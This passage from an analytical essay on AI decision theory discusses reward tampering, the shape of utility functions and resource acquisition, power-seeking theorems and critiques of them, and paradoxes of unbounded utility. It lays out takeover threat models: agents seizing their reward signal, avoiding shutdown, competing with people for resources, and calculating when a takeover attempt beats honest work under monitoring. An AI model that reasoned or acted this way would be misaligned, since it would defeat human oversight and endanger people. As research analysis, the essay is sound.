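Whether an agent tries to survive also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and proves that AIXI treats death like a state where the reward is 0 forever. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If they are all negative, it seeks death,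 because 0 is better than any reward it could get by staying alive.

If rewards range from −1 to 0 and death counts as 0, an agent that had seized its signal could do no better than being dead, so it would have no reason to guard the signal. But this range is a poor safety measure, because until the agent seized the signal, it would rather destroy itself than work.

### Six assumptions that lead to a takeover

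Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has already learned enough about the delusion box. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, consider how an agent in the real world would discover tampering for itself. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, they explain the idea with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

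Everything the agent has seen so far is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera records. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will rule out the number on the box and try to control what the camera records. Improving the world was only a means to a high reward, and controlling the camera's input is a better means.

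The full argument rests on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It can think of possible sources of its reward at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth its cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Experiments to tell the hypotheses apart are possible and cheap.
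5. If theory can't rule out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it. This includes taking permanent control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four imply only that the agent would tamper if it could get away with it. The last two turn this into a conflict over resources. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would openly misbehave, because people would notice and shut it down.

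Some designs violate one of the assumptions. The third probably fails for an agent that has only played chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth. The fourth is doubtful for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because an experiment would use up much of the time it cares about. Cohen has also designed a theoretical "pessimistic" agent that violates the second.

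Cohen doesn't expect such exceptions to be enough. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates a 10 percent chance that at least one assumption fails for every dangerously advanced agent built without special care, and calls that figure optimistic. This is a personal estimate, and it covers only agents already capable of taking over the world.

### Does more memory allow more reward?

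Reward never exceeds 1 in either of these models. Without that limit, hardware might matter more directly. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes a machine that tries to convert all the matter in the universe into memory so it can write down an ever larger number.

Each extra bit of memory doubles the largest whole number that a register can hold. An agent whose utility equaled the number in its register would take large risks for more memory. Suppose it can either stay as it is or accept a gamble that adds $k$ bits if it succeeds and destroys the agent if it fails. The agent would gamble whenever the chance of success is above roughly $1/2^k$. For 10 extra bits, it would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. For 100 extra bits, about 13 bytes, it would accept a chance of 1 in $10^{30}$.

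If this were right, reward would grow exponentially with compute, and no amount of hardware would be enough. There are at least three problems with it.

The agent may count reward only in its original format. Its decisions come from code that reads a particular register, say one of 64 bits. That code wouldn't treat a bigger number stored elsewhere as reward, just as a reward of 5 would mean nothing to Ring and Orseau's agent. To benefit from the bigger number, the agent would have to rewrite the code that defines its reward, and its present code gives it no reason to do so. It would still want to keep the original register at its maximum value.

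Even an agent that treats bigger numbers as more reward might be unable to compare them. If it calculates expected reward with 64-bit arithmetic, a plan to fill a 128-bit register either produces an error or gives the same maximum it already has. Many computers also use a number format that includes a value for infinity. An agent that wrote this value into its register couldn't improve on it, because infinity plus any positive number is still infinity.

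An agent could avoid the comparison problem by reasoning that the new number would be bigger, whatever it was. But an agent that can reason about numbers it hasn't written out could also store them in a more compact notation. Its 64 bits, read as an exponent, can represent $2^{2^{64}-1}$, which would take more than two billion gigabytes to write out in full. The agent would therefore gain more by changing its notation than by adding any memory it could realistically buy.

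Compact notation doesn't entirely remove the demand for memory, though. In any fixed notation, a longer expression can usually represent a larger number. If the notation allows computer programs, the largest number expressible in $n$ bits grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. So an agent that wanted the largest finite number it could name, in any notation, would always have a use for more memory.

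That is a strange goal, and a designer would have to create it deliberately. Theorists usually rule out unlimited rewards anyway. Everitt and Hutter, for example, assume bounded rewards so that the agent's expectations are well defined. The register-size argument is therefore a weak reason to expect endless resource acquisition. An agent with a maximum reward of 1 can have a better reason to keep acquiring resources, which is to go on receiving that reward.

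### What a ceiling changes

Suppose an agent has seized its signal and gets a reward of 1 at every step until something destroys it or takes the signal away. It survives each step with probability $s$, and it multiplies the value of a reward by a discount $g$ for every step it has to wait. Its expected total is

$$1 + gs + (gs)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-gs}.$$

With $g = 0.999$, the total can never exceed 1,000, however safe the agent becomes.

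| Risk of losing everything, per step | Expected total | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91 | |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 409 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 909 | 409 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 990 | 81 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999 | 9 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

The agent always gains from more security, but the gains soon become small, which limits the risks it will take. If its risk of destruction is 1 in 1,000 per step, it would accept almost a 50 percent chance of immediate destruction in exchange for perfect safety afterward. At 1 in 1,000,000, it would accept only about a 0.1 percent chance. By contrast, the agent that wants a bigger number takes absurd gambles however safe it already is.

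These shrinking returns come from the discount. Without one, the total is $1/(1-s)$, so each tenfold cut in risk multiplies the total by ten, even though no single reward exceeds 1. For a more patient agent with $g = 0.999999$, the gain lies in between. Cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 raises its total from 999 to about 500,000. An agent's demand for security therefore depends heavily on how far ahead it looks, even when its reward per step is capped.

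Faster hardware can also help a capped agent, but how much depends on whether its designer discounts reward by step or by clock time. Suppose the agent takes one step per second, and the outside world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it each second. At ten steps per second, the risk per step drops to about 1 in 10,000. If the discount applies to each step, this raises the expected total reward from 500 to 909, but the total can't pass 1,000, so the agent soon has little use for more speed. If the discount applies to each second, the total rises roughly in proportion to speed, and the agent would always benefit from a faster computer.

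### Expand, hide or stop worrying

Cohen and colleagues write in The Conversation that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so it would compete with humanity for every joule on Earth. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says the agent would act to raise its chance of maximum reward for the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$, an improvement of less than one part in a million. The agent places no value on saving energy for its own sake, so any improvement is enough if pursuing it doesn't reduce reward.

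Rivals might not restrain an agent that seizes its own reward signal. Cohen argues that two agents of similar power would probably cooperate, since a single defense against comets would protect both of their reward signals, and that they would exclude people from that cooperation.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that expanding doesn't reduce the agent's reward. A project to defend against comets could fail, provoke an attack or create new machines that the agent can't control. When the interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't simply alter its own code, Cohen replied that an agent nearly certain of maximum reward would be wary of doing things nobody had done before, such as breaking apart its own computer. The same caution could stop it from building an enormous fortress, because it would have to judge that each addition removed more risk than it created, and past some point that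 may not be true.

An agent that seizes its reward signal might be safer hiding than fighting people. Ring and Orseau suggest that their goal-seeking agent could reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A reward seeker needs only its signal, a small computer and some power, so it could perhaps leave the Earth to people and take a large battery into empty space, where nobody would have much reason to follow.

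One reply is that the people who built one such agent might build another, which could come looking for resources instead of hiding. The first agent therefore has to compare its chance of losing the signal if it hides with its chance of losing it in a fight, and no general argument shows which is greater. If it is vastly more capable than its opponents, fighting may be safer. The other reply is that a battery eventually runs out, so an agent that takes more energy can last longer. How much this matters depends on the agent's patience. With a discount factor of $g = 0.999$ per step, 95 percent of the greatest possible total reward comes from the first 3,000 steps, and a modest battery would be enough. An agent with no discount would want all the energy it could get.

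A competent planner would not edit the part of its program that estimates its chance of survival so that the answer was always 100 percent, even though this looks easier than either alternative. It would judge the edit by its *current* estimate. False confidence wouldn't stop an asteroid, and it would make the agent careless. Cohen similarly argues that an agent that set the memory cell holding its reward to the maximum and did nothing else would still predict that people would shut it down the next day.

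Programs that don't plan this well may behave differently. Yampolskiy recounts that Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that could revise its own rules, came to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then met its new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. In one version of Metoyer's grid-world experiment, only 3 of 20 agents learned the task when each press of the reset button reduced the reward by 0.01, but all 20 learned it when the penalty was 0.1. How easily a real program starts tampering with its reward may depend more on such details of training than on what a perfect planner would choose.

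Even AIXI can become more confident about its safety without editing anything. Martin and colleagues show that its estimate of its own risk of death falls toward 0 the longer it survives, whatever the true risk, because a surviving agent has only ever observed survival. In the formula above, its estimate of $s$ approaches 1, so further security seems to be worth almost nothing. It might still keep building defenses, because the estimate applies only to the course of action it is following, and it may still expect other courses to kill it. If it has always added to its defenses, it could believe that it is safe only as long as it continues.

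### Rewards of only zero or one

One proposed remedy is to build an agent that values a reward of 1 and treats every other number as 0. This restriction has to be part of how the agent makes decisions, because an agent that controls its signal could ignore a limit on the signal itself. Such an agent gains nothing from a register that can hold larger numbers. It should seize its signal only if that makes a reward of 1 more likely, so people could deter it by making a takeover dangerous and honest work a reliable way to earn the reward.

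To test this, suppose the agent's honest work earns a 1 on 95 percent of steps, because people sometimes misjudge it, and that people replace it with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per step. With $g = 0.999$, its expected total from honest work is 0.95 × 500, or about 475. If it attempts a takeover and succeeds, it gets a 1 at every step with a risk of only 1 in 1,000,000, for a total of 999. If it fails, it gets nothing. The attempt is worthwhile once its chance of success is above

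$$\frac{475}{999} \approx 48\%.$$

If people could make the honest agent's position as secure as the usurper's, its total reward would rise to about 949, and a takeover would need a 95 percent chance of success to be worth attempting. That is much better, but an agent far more capable than its overseers might still have that chance. Stricter monitoring could backfire. If it caught more takeovers but wrongly penalized honest work on another 5 percent of steps, the required chance would fall to 90 percent.

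None of these figures depends on the rewards being binary. An agent that maximizes expected reward is indifferent between a steady 0.95 and a 95 percent chance of 1, so it would make the same choices if rewards could take any value up to 1. Binary rewards remove the incentive to store a bigger number, but not the incentive to make the maximum more certain, which drives Cohen's argument. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* concludes that preventing wireheading requires systems that can't gain control of their reward signals. Changing the signal's values doesn't stop an agent from gaining control of it.

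A reward that the agent can collect only once would do more to limit its demand for resources. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a reward of this kind, worth 1 when its observations satisfy the goal and 0 otherwise. It still cheats, because it prefers to succeed sooner. If the goal takes ten steps to reach and three to fake, the agent uses the delusion box once it puts the chance that the box exists above 1 in 128. After collecting its reward, it has nothing to protect and no use for more energy or hardware. It also has no reason to keep working, so its owners would need a new reward, or a new agent, for every task.

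## How the shape of a utility function sets the demand for resources

Unlike a one-off reward, most goals give an agent some lasting use for more resources. How useful those resources are depends on how utility changes as they grow. Let $u(r)$ be the utility of the best outcome an agent can bring about with $r$ units of resources. Assume for now that the agent knows exactly what each amount would achieve.

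### Four properties of a utility function

People often run together four properties that $u$ can have:

- *Unbounded*: with enough resources, utility passes any number you care to name.
- *Linear*: every extra unit adds the same amount.
- *Always increasing*: every extra unit adds something, however little.
- *Satiable*: utility reaches its maximum at some finite amount, and further units add nothing.

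| Utility from $r$ units | Unbounded? | Linear? | Always increasing? | Satiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| $\log(1+r)$ | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| $1-e^{-r/100}$ | No | No | Yes | No |
| 1 if $r \geq 100$, otherwise 0 | No | No | No | Yes |

The linear function has all of the first three properties, which may be why people confuse them. Anyone who says that a machine with bounded utility would eventually have enough assumes its utility is also satiable, like the step function in the last row.

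The next table shows the value of each tenfold increase in resources. The last two rows show the number of units at which the agent stops, first with a utility penalty of 0.01 for every tenfold increase, then with a penalty of 0.001 for every unit. Utility has no common scale, so the numbers can only be compared within a column.

| Increase in resources | $r$ | $\log(1+r)$ | $1-e^{-r/100}$ | Step at 100 |
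|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 1.70 | 0.085 | 0 |
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 2.22 | 0.537 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 2.29 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 2.30 | 0.000045 | 0 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 2.30 | about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | 0 |
| Stops at, if each tenfold increase costs 0.01 | never | never | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stops at, if each unit costs 0.001 | never | 999 | 230 | 100 |

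The logarithmic agent has unbounded utility, yet it stops acquiring resources at 999 units if each unit has a fixed price. If each tenfold increase has a fixed price, it never stops, because each increase adds about 2.3 to its utility. How costs grow therefore matters as much as whether utility has a ceiling, which is why self-copying probes could make such a difference.

Two functions with the same ceiling can also lead to very different demands. The function $r/(r+100)$ has the same ceiling of 1 as $1-e^{-r/100}$ but approaches it much more slowly. If a tenfold increase in resources carries a utility penalty of only 0.000001, an agent with the exponential function stops at 10,000 units, while an agent with the slower function stops at 100 million.

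The shape also affects what an agent would risk. Suppose each agent has 1,000 units and can stake them all on a chance of getting 10,000. The linear agent accepts if its chance of winning is above 10 percent. The logarithmic agent needs 75 percent, the exponential agent needs 99.995 percent, and the agent with the step function has nothing to gain. Taking resources by force is a gamble of this kind, so a nearly satisfied agent with bounded utility has much less reason to fight for more, even if it would accept more as a gift. (Unbounded utility can also let tiny chances of vast payoffs dominate an agent's choices.)

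### Bounded goals that still expand

If resources are free, an agent with the exponential utility function takes more no matter how many it already has. In practice, limited numerical precision might stop it. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, $1-e^{-r/100}$ rounds to 1 once $r$ passes about 3,700, so a program that compared its plans by this value would be satiable even though its utility function is not. A program that stored the distance from the ceiling, $e^{-r/100}$, could distinguish its plans at much larger values of $r$.

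An agent with a yes-or-no goal can keep using resources to check its work, like the paperclip maker that Bostrom describes. Such a goal may therefore be less safe than it looks, even though more resources can't make a completed goal any more complete.

Say the agent is 99 percent sure that it has succeeded, and each round of checks finds and fixes nine-tenths of the mistakes that might remain. After $n$ rounds its expected utility is

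$$1 - 0.01 \times 10^{-n}.$$

Four rounds of checking raise the agent's confidence from 99 percent to 99.9999 percent, and a fifth would raise it further. This is the same exponential function as before, with rounds of checking in place of units of resources. The agent's uncertainty therefore makes its demand for resources insatiable, even though its utility is satiable over outcomes.

The calculation assumes that every round catches mistakes the earlier ones missed. If all the rounds use the same faulty counter, extra rounds soon stop helping. The agent might then want a different kind of counter, or a better theory of how counters fail, so shared faults would slow the expansion but might not end it.

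Goals that compare the agent with others can also keep it expanding. Bostrom notes that much human accumulation is about status. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it has more than its neighbor and 0 otherwise. If the neighbor has 100 units, the agent is satisfied with 101. But if the neighbor has the same goal, each has a reason to overtake the other, and neither has enough for long. This happens even though both utility functions are bounded and each agent could be satisfied if the other's amount stayed fixed.

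### What stops expansion

A cost stops an agent only if it lowers the agent's own utility. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing. The bill gives the owner a reason to switch the machine off, but the machine has no reason to save electricity unless its goals include saving it or it has another use for the power.

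Where checking does lower the agent's utility, even a small loss can be enough to stop it. If each round of checks lowers the paperclip agent's utility by 0.0001, it stops after two rounds, at 99.99 percent, because a third would add only 0.00009. At the start, all the possible rounds together are worth at most 0.01 to it, so it would reject any plan with more than a 1 percent chance of ruining the paperclips. The risk of its own destruction might not deter it, though, because if the paperclips are safe without it, it loses only the chance to check them.

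Compute can take more resources to maintain than its benefits justify. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent whose remaining task is easy could likewise be better off with a smaller computer.

A satiated agent stops wanting resources even if acquiring them has no drawback, but only if more resources couldn't make it more certain that its goal is met. The agent that wants fourteen stars to exist nearly meets this condition. Designers could look for more practical goals that also leave little to check. For example, "submit one answer" leaves much less to check than "make sure the answer is right".

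Time limits work if they are short enough. An agent that cares only about what happens before Friday has no use for a probe that returns its first resources on Saturday. Discounting the future is less reliable. With a discount of $g$ per year, an expansion that costs $c$ now and brings a benefit $b$ after $d$ years is worthwhile if

$$g^d\, b > c.$$

If the same opportunity comes up a million years from now, the agent discounts both the initial loss and the later gain by the same extra factor, so the comparison doesn't change. Bostrom uses this point to explain why an impatient agent need not reach a date after which it stops expanding. The delay within each expansion does matter: with $g = 0.99$ and a wait of 500 years, the gain has to be about 150 times the loss.

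An agent whose goals concern only one place may still seek resources elsewhere. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still collect resources from the rest of the universe to build computers that find better ways to run the planet, and to strengthen the planet's defenses. A restriction on where the agent's goals apply therefore has to come with a restriction on where it may act.

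A goal can also directly give an agent a reason not to acquire resources. Bostrom mentions agents with a final value that requires them to abstain from certain technologies, or a binding commitment not to develop them. The exact goal matters a lot, because an agent that wants the asteroid belt to remain untouched might build a fleet to keep miners out, while one that only wants never to touch it *itself* has no such reason. Another reader of *Superintelligence 12* suggested telling the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or stopping the world from going on as usual. This would rule out endless checking if somebody could define "as usual" for a machine, which is probably the hard part.

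### A ceiling that rises with compute

All of these examples have a fixed ceiling. If an agent's capacity for reward grows with its compute, the ceiling moves. Suppose a mind running on $c$ units of compute can have a utility of at most $M(c)$, and approaches that limit as it spends $r$ further units on whatever it values:

$$u(r, c) = M(c)\,(1 - e^{-r/k}).$$

Now let the agent divide a total of $R$ units equally between the two uses. Then

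$$u(r, c) < M(c) \quad \text{for every } r, \text{ but}$$

$$u(R/2,\, R/2) = M(R/2)\,(1 - e^{-R/2k}) \to \infty \quad \text{as } R \to \infty, \text{ if } M(c) \to \infty.$$

An agent's utility is bounded if its mind stays the same size, but unbounded if it can keep enlarging its mind. For example, let $M(c) = \sqrt{c}$ and $k = 10$. If the agent divides 200 units equally, it has 100 units of compute and a utility of about 10. Without more compute, additional resources can't raise its utility above 10. If it divides 20,000 units equally, its utility is about 100, and with 2 million units it is about 1,000.

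This agent will still stop acquiring resources once getting another unit takes away more utility than it adds. If getting each unit takes away 0.001 of utility and the agent keeps dividing its resources equally, it stops at about 125,000 units. Its utility can also grow without limit only if $M(c)$ does. If $M(c)$ levels off at 50, so does the agent's utility. Research on brains and species doesn't show whether the maximum for pleasure levels off in minds far larger than any animal's.

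The agent also has to care about the absolute amount of reward. If its utility is instead the fraction of its capacity that it has filled, $M(c)$ cancels out and a larger mind brings no benefit. A larger mind may even be a disadvantage if its capacity takes more resources to fill. Maximizing the amount of reward and maximizing the fraction filled are similar goals for a person, but very different ones for an agent that can rebuild itself.

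### What the power-seeking theorems prove

These examples each start from a particular utility function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to work out what agents would do across a wide range of goals. They modelled each world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent follows the plan that brings the highest total or average reward.

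*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with a version of the video game Pac-Man that has three possible endings. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can end up with either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death gets the highest reward in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so most of the assignments favor going right.

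The general proof swaps rewards between outcomes. Whenever death has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with the cherry's produces an arrangement that favors survival. If one set of options contains a copy of another, and the layout of the world meets certain conditions, at least as many arrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli show that if the larger set contains a million separate copies, at least a million times as many arrangements favor it. Being shut down usually leaves an agent in a single state forever, so in many worlds that meet these conditions, most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown.

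Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state $s$ as how well it could do from there, on average, across many reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $V^*_R$ is the highest discounted total reward the agent could get under $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front converts the total into something like an average per step.

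If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, and with $n$ such states its power is $n/(n+1)$. Power therefore always increases with $n$ but stays below 1. The second option adds about 0.17, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001. So even if the theorems are correct, a very small penalty could stop an agent from collecting more options.

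The results also hold for bounded rewards. With a finite number of states, every reward function has a maximum, and rearranging the rewards among the states doesn't change it. The results apply even to yes-or-no goals. If one of Pac-Man's three endings is worth 1 and the others 0, two of the three possible goals require survival.

The theorems aren't true by definition, because the action that leads to greater power isn't always best for most reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions.

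The original theorems apply only to agents that choose the best possible plan, a requirement Turner and Tadepalli drop. Their version depends on whether changing the goals an agent is trained on can redirect it from one outcome to another. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which they discuss, the first room contains a key and a sword lies several rooms away. A training method that can explore those rooms produces an agent that stays for the key or leaves for the sword, depending on which is worth more. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it go for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

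None of these theorems proves that agents gather resources without limit. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems also count how many reward functions favor an action, but don't measure how strongly each one favors it. A goal for which survival is better by one part in a million counts as much as a goal that depends on survival completely. An agent's demand for resources depends on how strongly it favors having them, because it has to weigh that benefit against the downsides of getting them.

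### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such results fall far short of showing that AI would take over. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught. An agent can find something useful and still object more strongly to what it would have to do to get it. Predicting catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that people permanently lost control.

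Thorstad first objects that the theorems concern a different claim. They show that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, and "power" in them means only being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent could seek that kind of power to save the whales. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

A second objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same counting argument most agents should go there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. But a sensible agent might see that all these states are much the same and not go, in which case counting states is a poor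 way to predict what agents do.

Turner and Tadepalli's treatment of *Montezuma's Revenge* suggests a partial answer. Their agent's reward depends on the items it is carrying, not on each separate screen. If rewards depend on a few such features, a million states that differ only in which sheep the agent is counting are effectively one state, and their number no longer makes Dreamland more attractive. This seems like the right way to count, but it requires assuming which features the agent cares about, and the counting argument was attractive because it seemed to need few such assumptions.

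Thorstad's most serious objection is that real agents act on the goals they have, not on rearranged versions of them. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling the values of these acts would favor a crime, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one. Likewise, the number of possible reward functions that favor seizing power is weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

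Turner and colleagues accept part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The remaining disagreement is about training, which the theorems don't model. Thorstad expects a capable system to learn enough morality to avoid the worst goals. He reports that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumors for research when asked to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a much more capable agent would do with real power.

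*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives a more general reply. It covers any agent that maximizes expected utility over a finite set of outcomes, with utilities between 0 and 1, and doesn't assume that utility is a sum of rewards over time. It concludes that power is useful for most goals in this setting too, but it also proves that power can't rank all of an agent's options. Two options may each be better for different goals, with neither giving more power overall, and then the result doesn't predict which one the agent will choose. Its predictions are better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but nobody has observed such an agent. The theorems are least informative about the modest choices of today's systems.

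### How much concern for people is enough

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that addresses resources directly. The model divides a universe into regions, each with resources that an agent can use there or move elsewhere. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities across the regions. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it strips out the resources whenever that helps it elsewhere. If it does care, but the region's best and worst states differ in utility by at most $c$, it still takes resources from the region whenever that would gain it more than $c$ elsewhere.

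Thorstad replies that this is an ordinary trade-off problem with familiar solutions. Designers could give a large weight to the region where people live, make the agent risk-averse, or have it ignore any plan that people would probably judge catastrophic. They could also bound its utility.

The earlier table shows when a bound would help. Suppose people's region holds 900 units of resources, and the agent's concern for the region is worth 0.3 in utility. An agent with the exponential function and 100 units of its own would take the resources, because the gain of 0.368 would exceed 0.3. If it already had 1,000 units, it would gain less than 0.000045 and would leave them alone. If its concern were worth 1 or more, it would never take them, because its other goals can't be worth that much. A linear agent would leave them alone only if its concern exceeded 900, and that threshold would rise with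 the region's resources.

A bound on the utility an agent can get from its other goals therefore protects people only if the bound is low compared with how much the agent cares about them. If the bound rises with compute while that concern stays fixed, an agent that keeps growing will eventually have enough to gain from taking people's resources to outweigh its concern for them.

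## Paradoxes of unbounded utility and the costs of a bound

It isn't clear that a coherent agent can have unbounded utility. When infinitely many outcomes are possible, such an agent can't assign a value to some gambles or compare some plans. Bounding its utility removes most of these problems but leads to some strange preferences.

### The St. Petersburg gamble

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of utility if that happens on the first flip, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected utility is

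$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 + \tfrac18 \cdot 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty.$$

An agent whose utility equals its resources would give up a million units to play the St. Petersburg game once, although it would come out ahead only about once in 524,000 plays.

Equating the gamble with an infinite prize would also be wrong, as *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) points out. A version of the gamble that pays nothing if it runs past $n$ flips is worth $n$, so the full gamble is worth more than any finite amount. But the gamble always pays a finite prize, so a certain outcome worth more than every finite amount would be better than the gamble. No certain outcome is therefore worth exactly as much as the gamble.

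Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, whose utility is proportional to money and who owns a ticket for one St. Petersburg gamble. A stranger across town offers to trade her a ticket for a separate St. Petersburg gamble, plus $100, for her own. Lin pays $50 for the ride, then learns on arrival that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still unplayed and worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without trading. She would have made the same decision whatever the stranger's ticket had paid. Lin was therefore certain to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed home, even though each choice followed her preferences.

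With prizes in units of resources, an agent that starts with nothing and has the bounded utility function $1-e^{-r/100}$ values the gamble about as much as 7 units for certain. An agent with the utility function $\log(1+r)$ values it at about 4 units, but this function is unbounded, so larger prizes can still make the expected utility infinite. If the prize is $e^{2^n}-1$ units when the first heads comes on flip $n$, the logarithmic agent's utility from that prize is $2^n$, as in the original gamble.

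### Plans that expected utility can't compare

An agent can face this problem even if nobody offers it a bet. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that for agents that consider every computable environment, as AIXI does, a computable utility function always has a well-defined expected value if and only if it is bounded.

The proof works because short programs can output enormous numbers. Suppose the agent halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description. A program that outputs $10^{10^{10}}$ might take 300 bits, so its probability is about $10^{-90}$. If the output is the agent's utility, the hypothesis still contributes about $10^{10^{10}-90}$ to the expected value. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, and their utilities grow faster than any computable rule can shrink their probabilities.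 Infinitely many terms in the sum therefore have a size of at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly. If such an agent's utility depends on what it perceives and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every plan is infinite or undefined. The agent then can't use expected utility to compare taking over a galaxy with doing nothing.

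The paper lists four ways to avoid the problem. The agent could care about the world instead of its perceptions, although a similar proof might cover some of those goals. Its utility function could be uncomputable, but that would not help an engineer. It could consider fewer hypotheses. Finally, its utility could be bounded, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest option. AIXI's rewards are already bounded. As Heinisch explains in *Universal agents and utility functions*, they are part of its perceptions, and it has only finitely many possible perceptions at each step.

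An agent with bounded utility may still have no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of a utility function for which the agent should act eventually, but always does better by waiting one more step. Something similar could happen with expansion if an agent gets a utility of $1-1/n$ for stopping at step $n$ and 0 for never stopping. Its utility can't exceed 1, but stopping one step later is always better, so there is no best time to stop.

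### Which principles conflict

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, shows that the trouble doesn't depend on calculating expected utility. Three principles can't all be true of an agent's preferences:

- *Antisymmetry*: no gamble is both better and worse than another.
- *Unbounded utilities*: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
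- *Dominance*: replacing every prize in a gamble with something better makes the gamble better, even if there are infinitely many prizes.

Let $x_0$ be getting nothing, and let $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ be the series of outcomes. Consider the gamble

$$G = \tfrac12 x_0 + \tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac18 x_2 + \tfrac1{16} x_3 + \dots,$$

where the fractions are probabilities. Now replace $x_0$ with a coin flip between nothing and $x_1$, replace $x_1$ with a coin flip between nothing and $x_2$, and so on. Each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before, so every replacement is an improvement, and by dominance the new gamble is better than $G$. But its chance of $x_1$ is half of one half, its chance of $x_2$ is half of a quarter, and so on, which makes it the same gamble. $G$ is better than itself.

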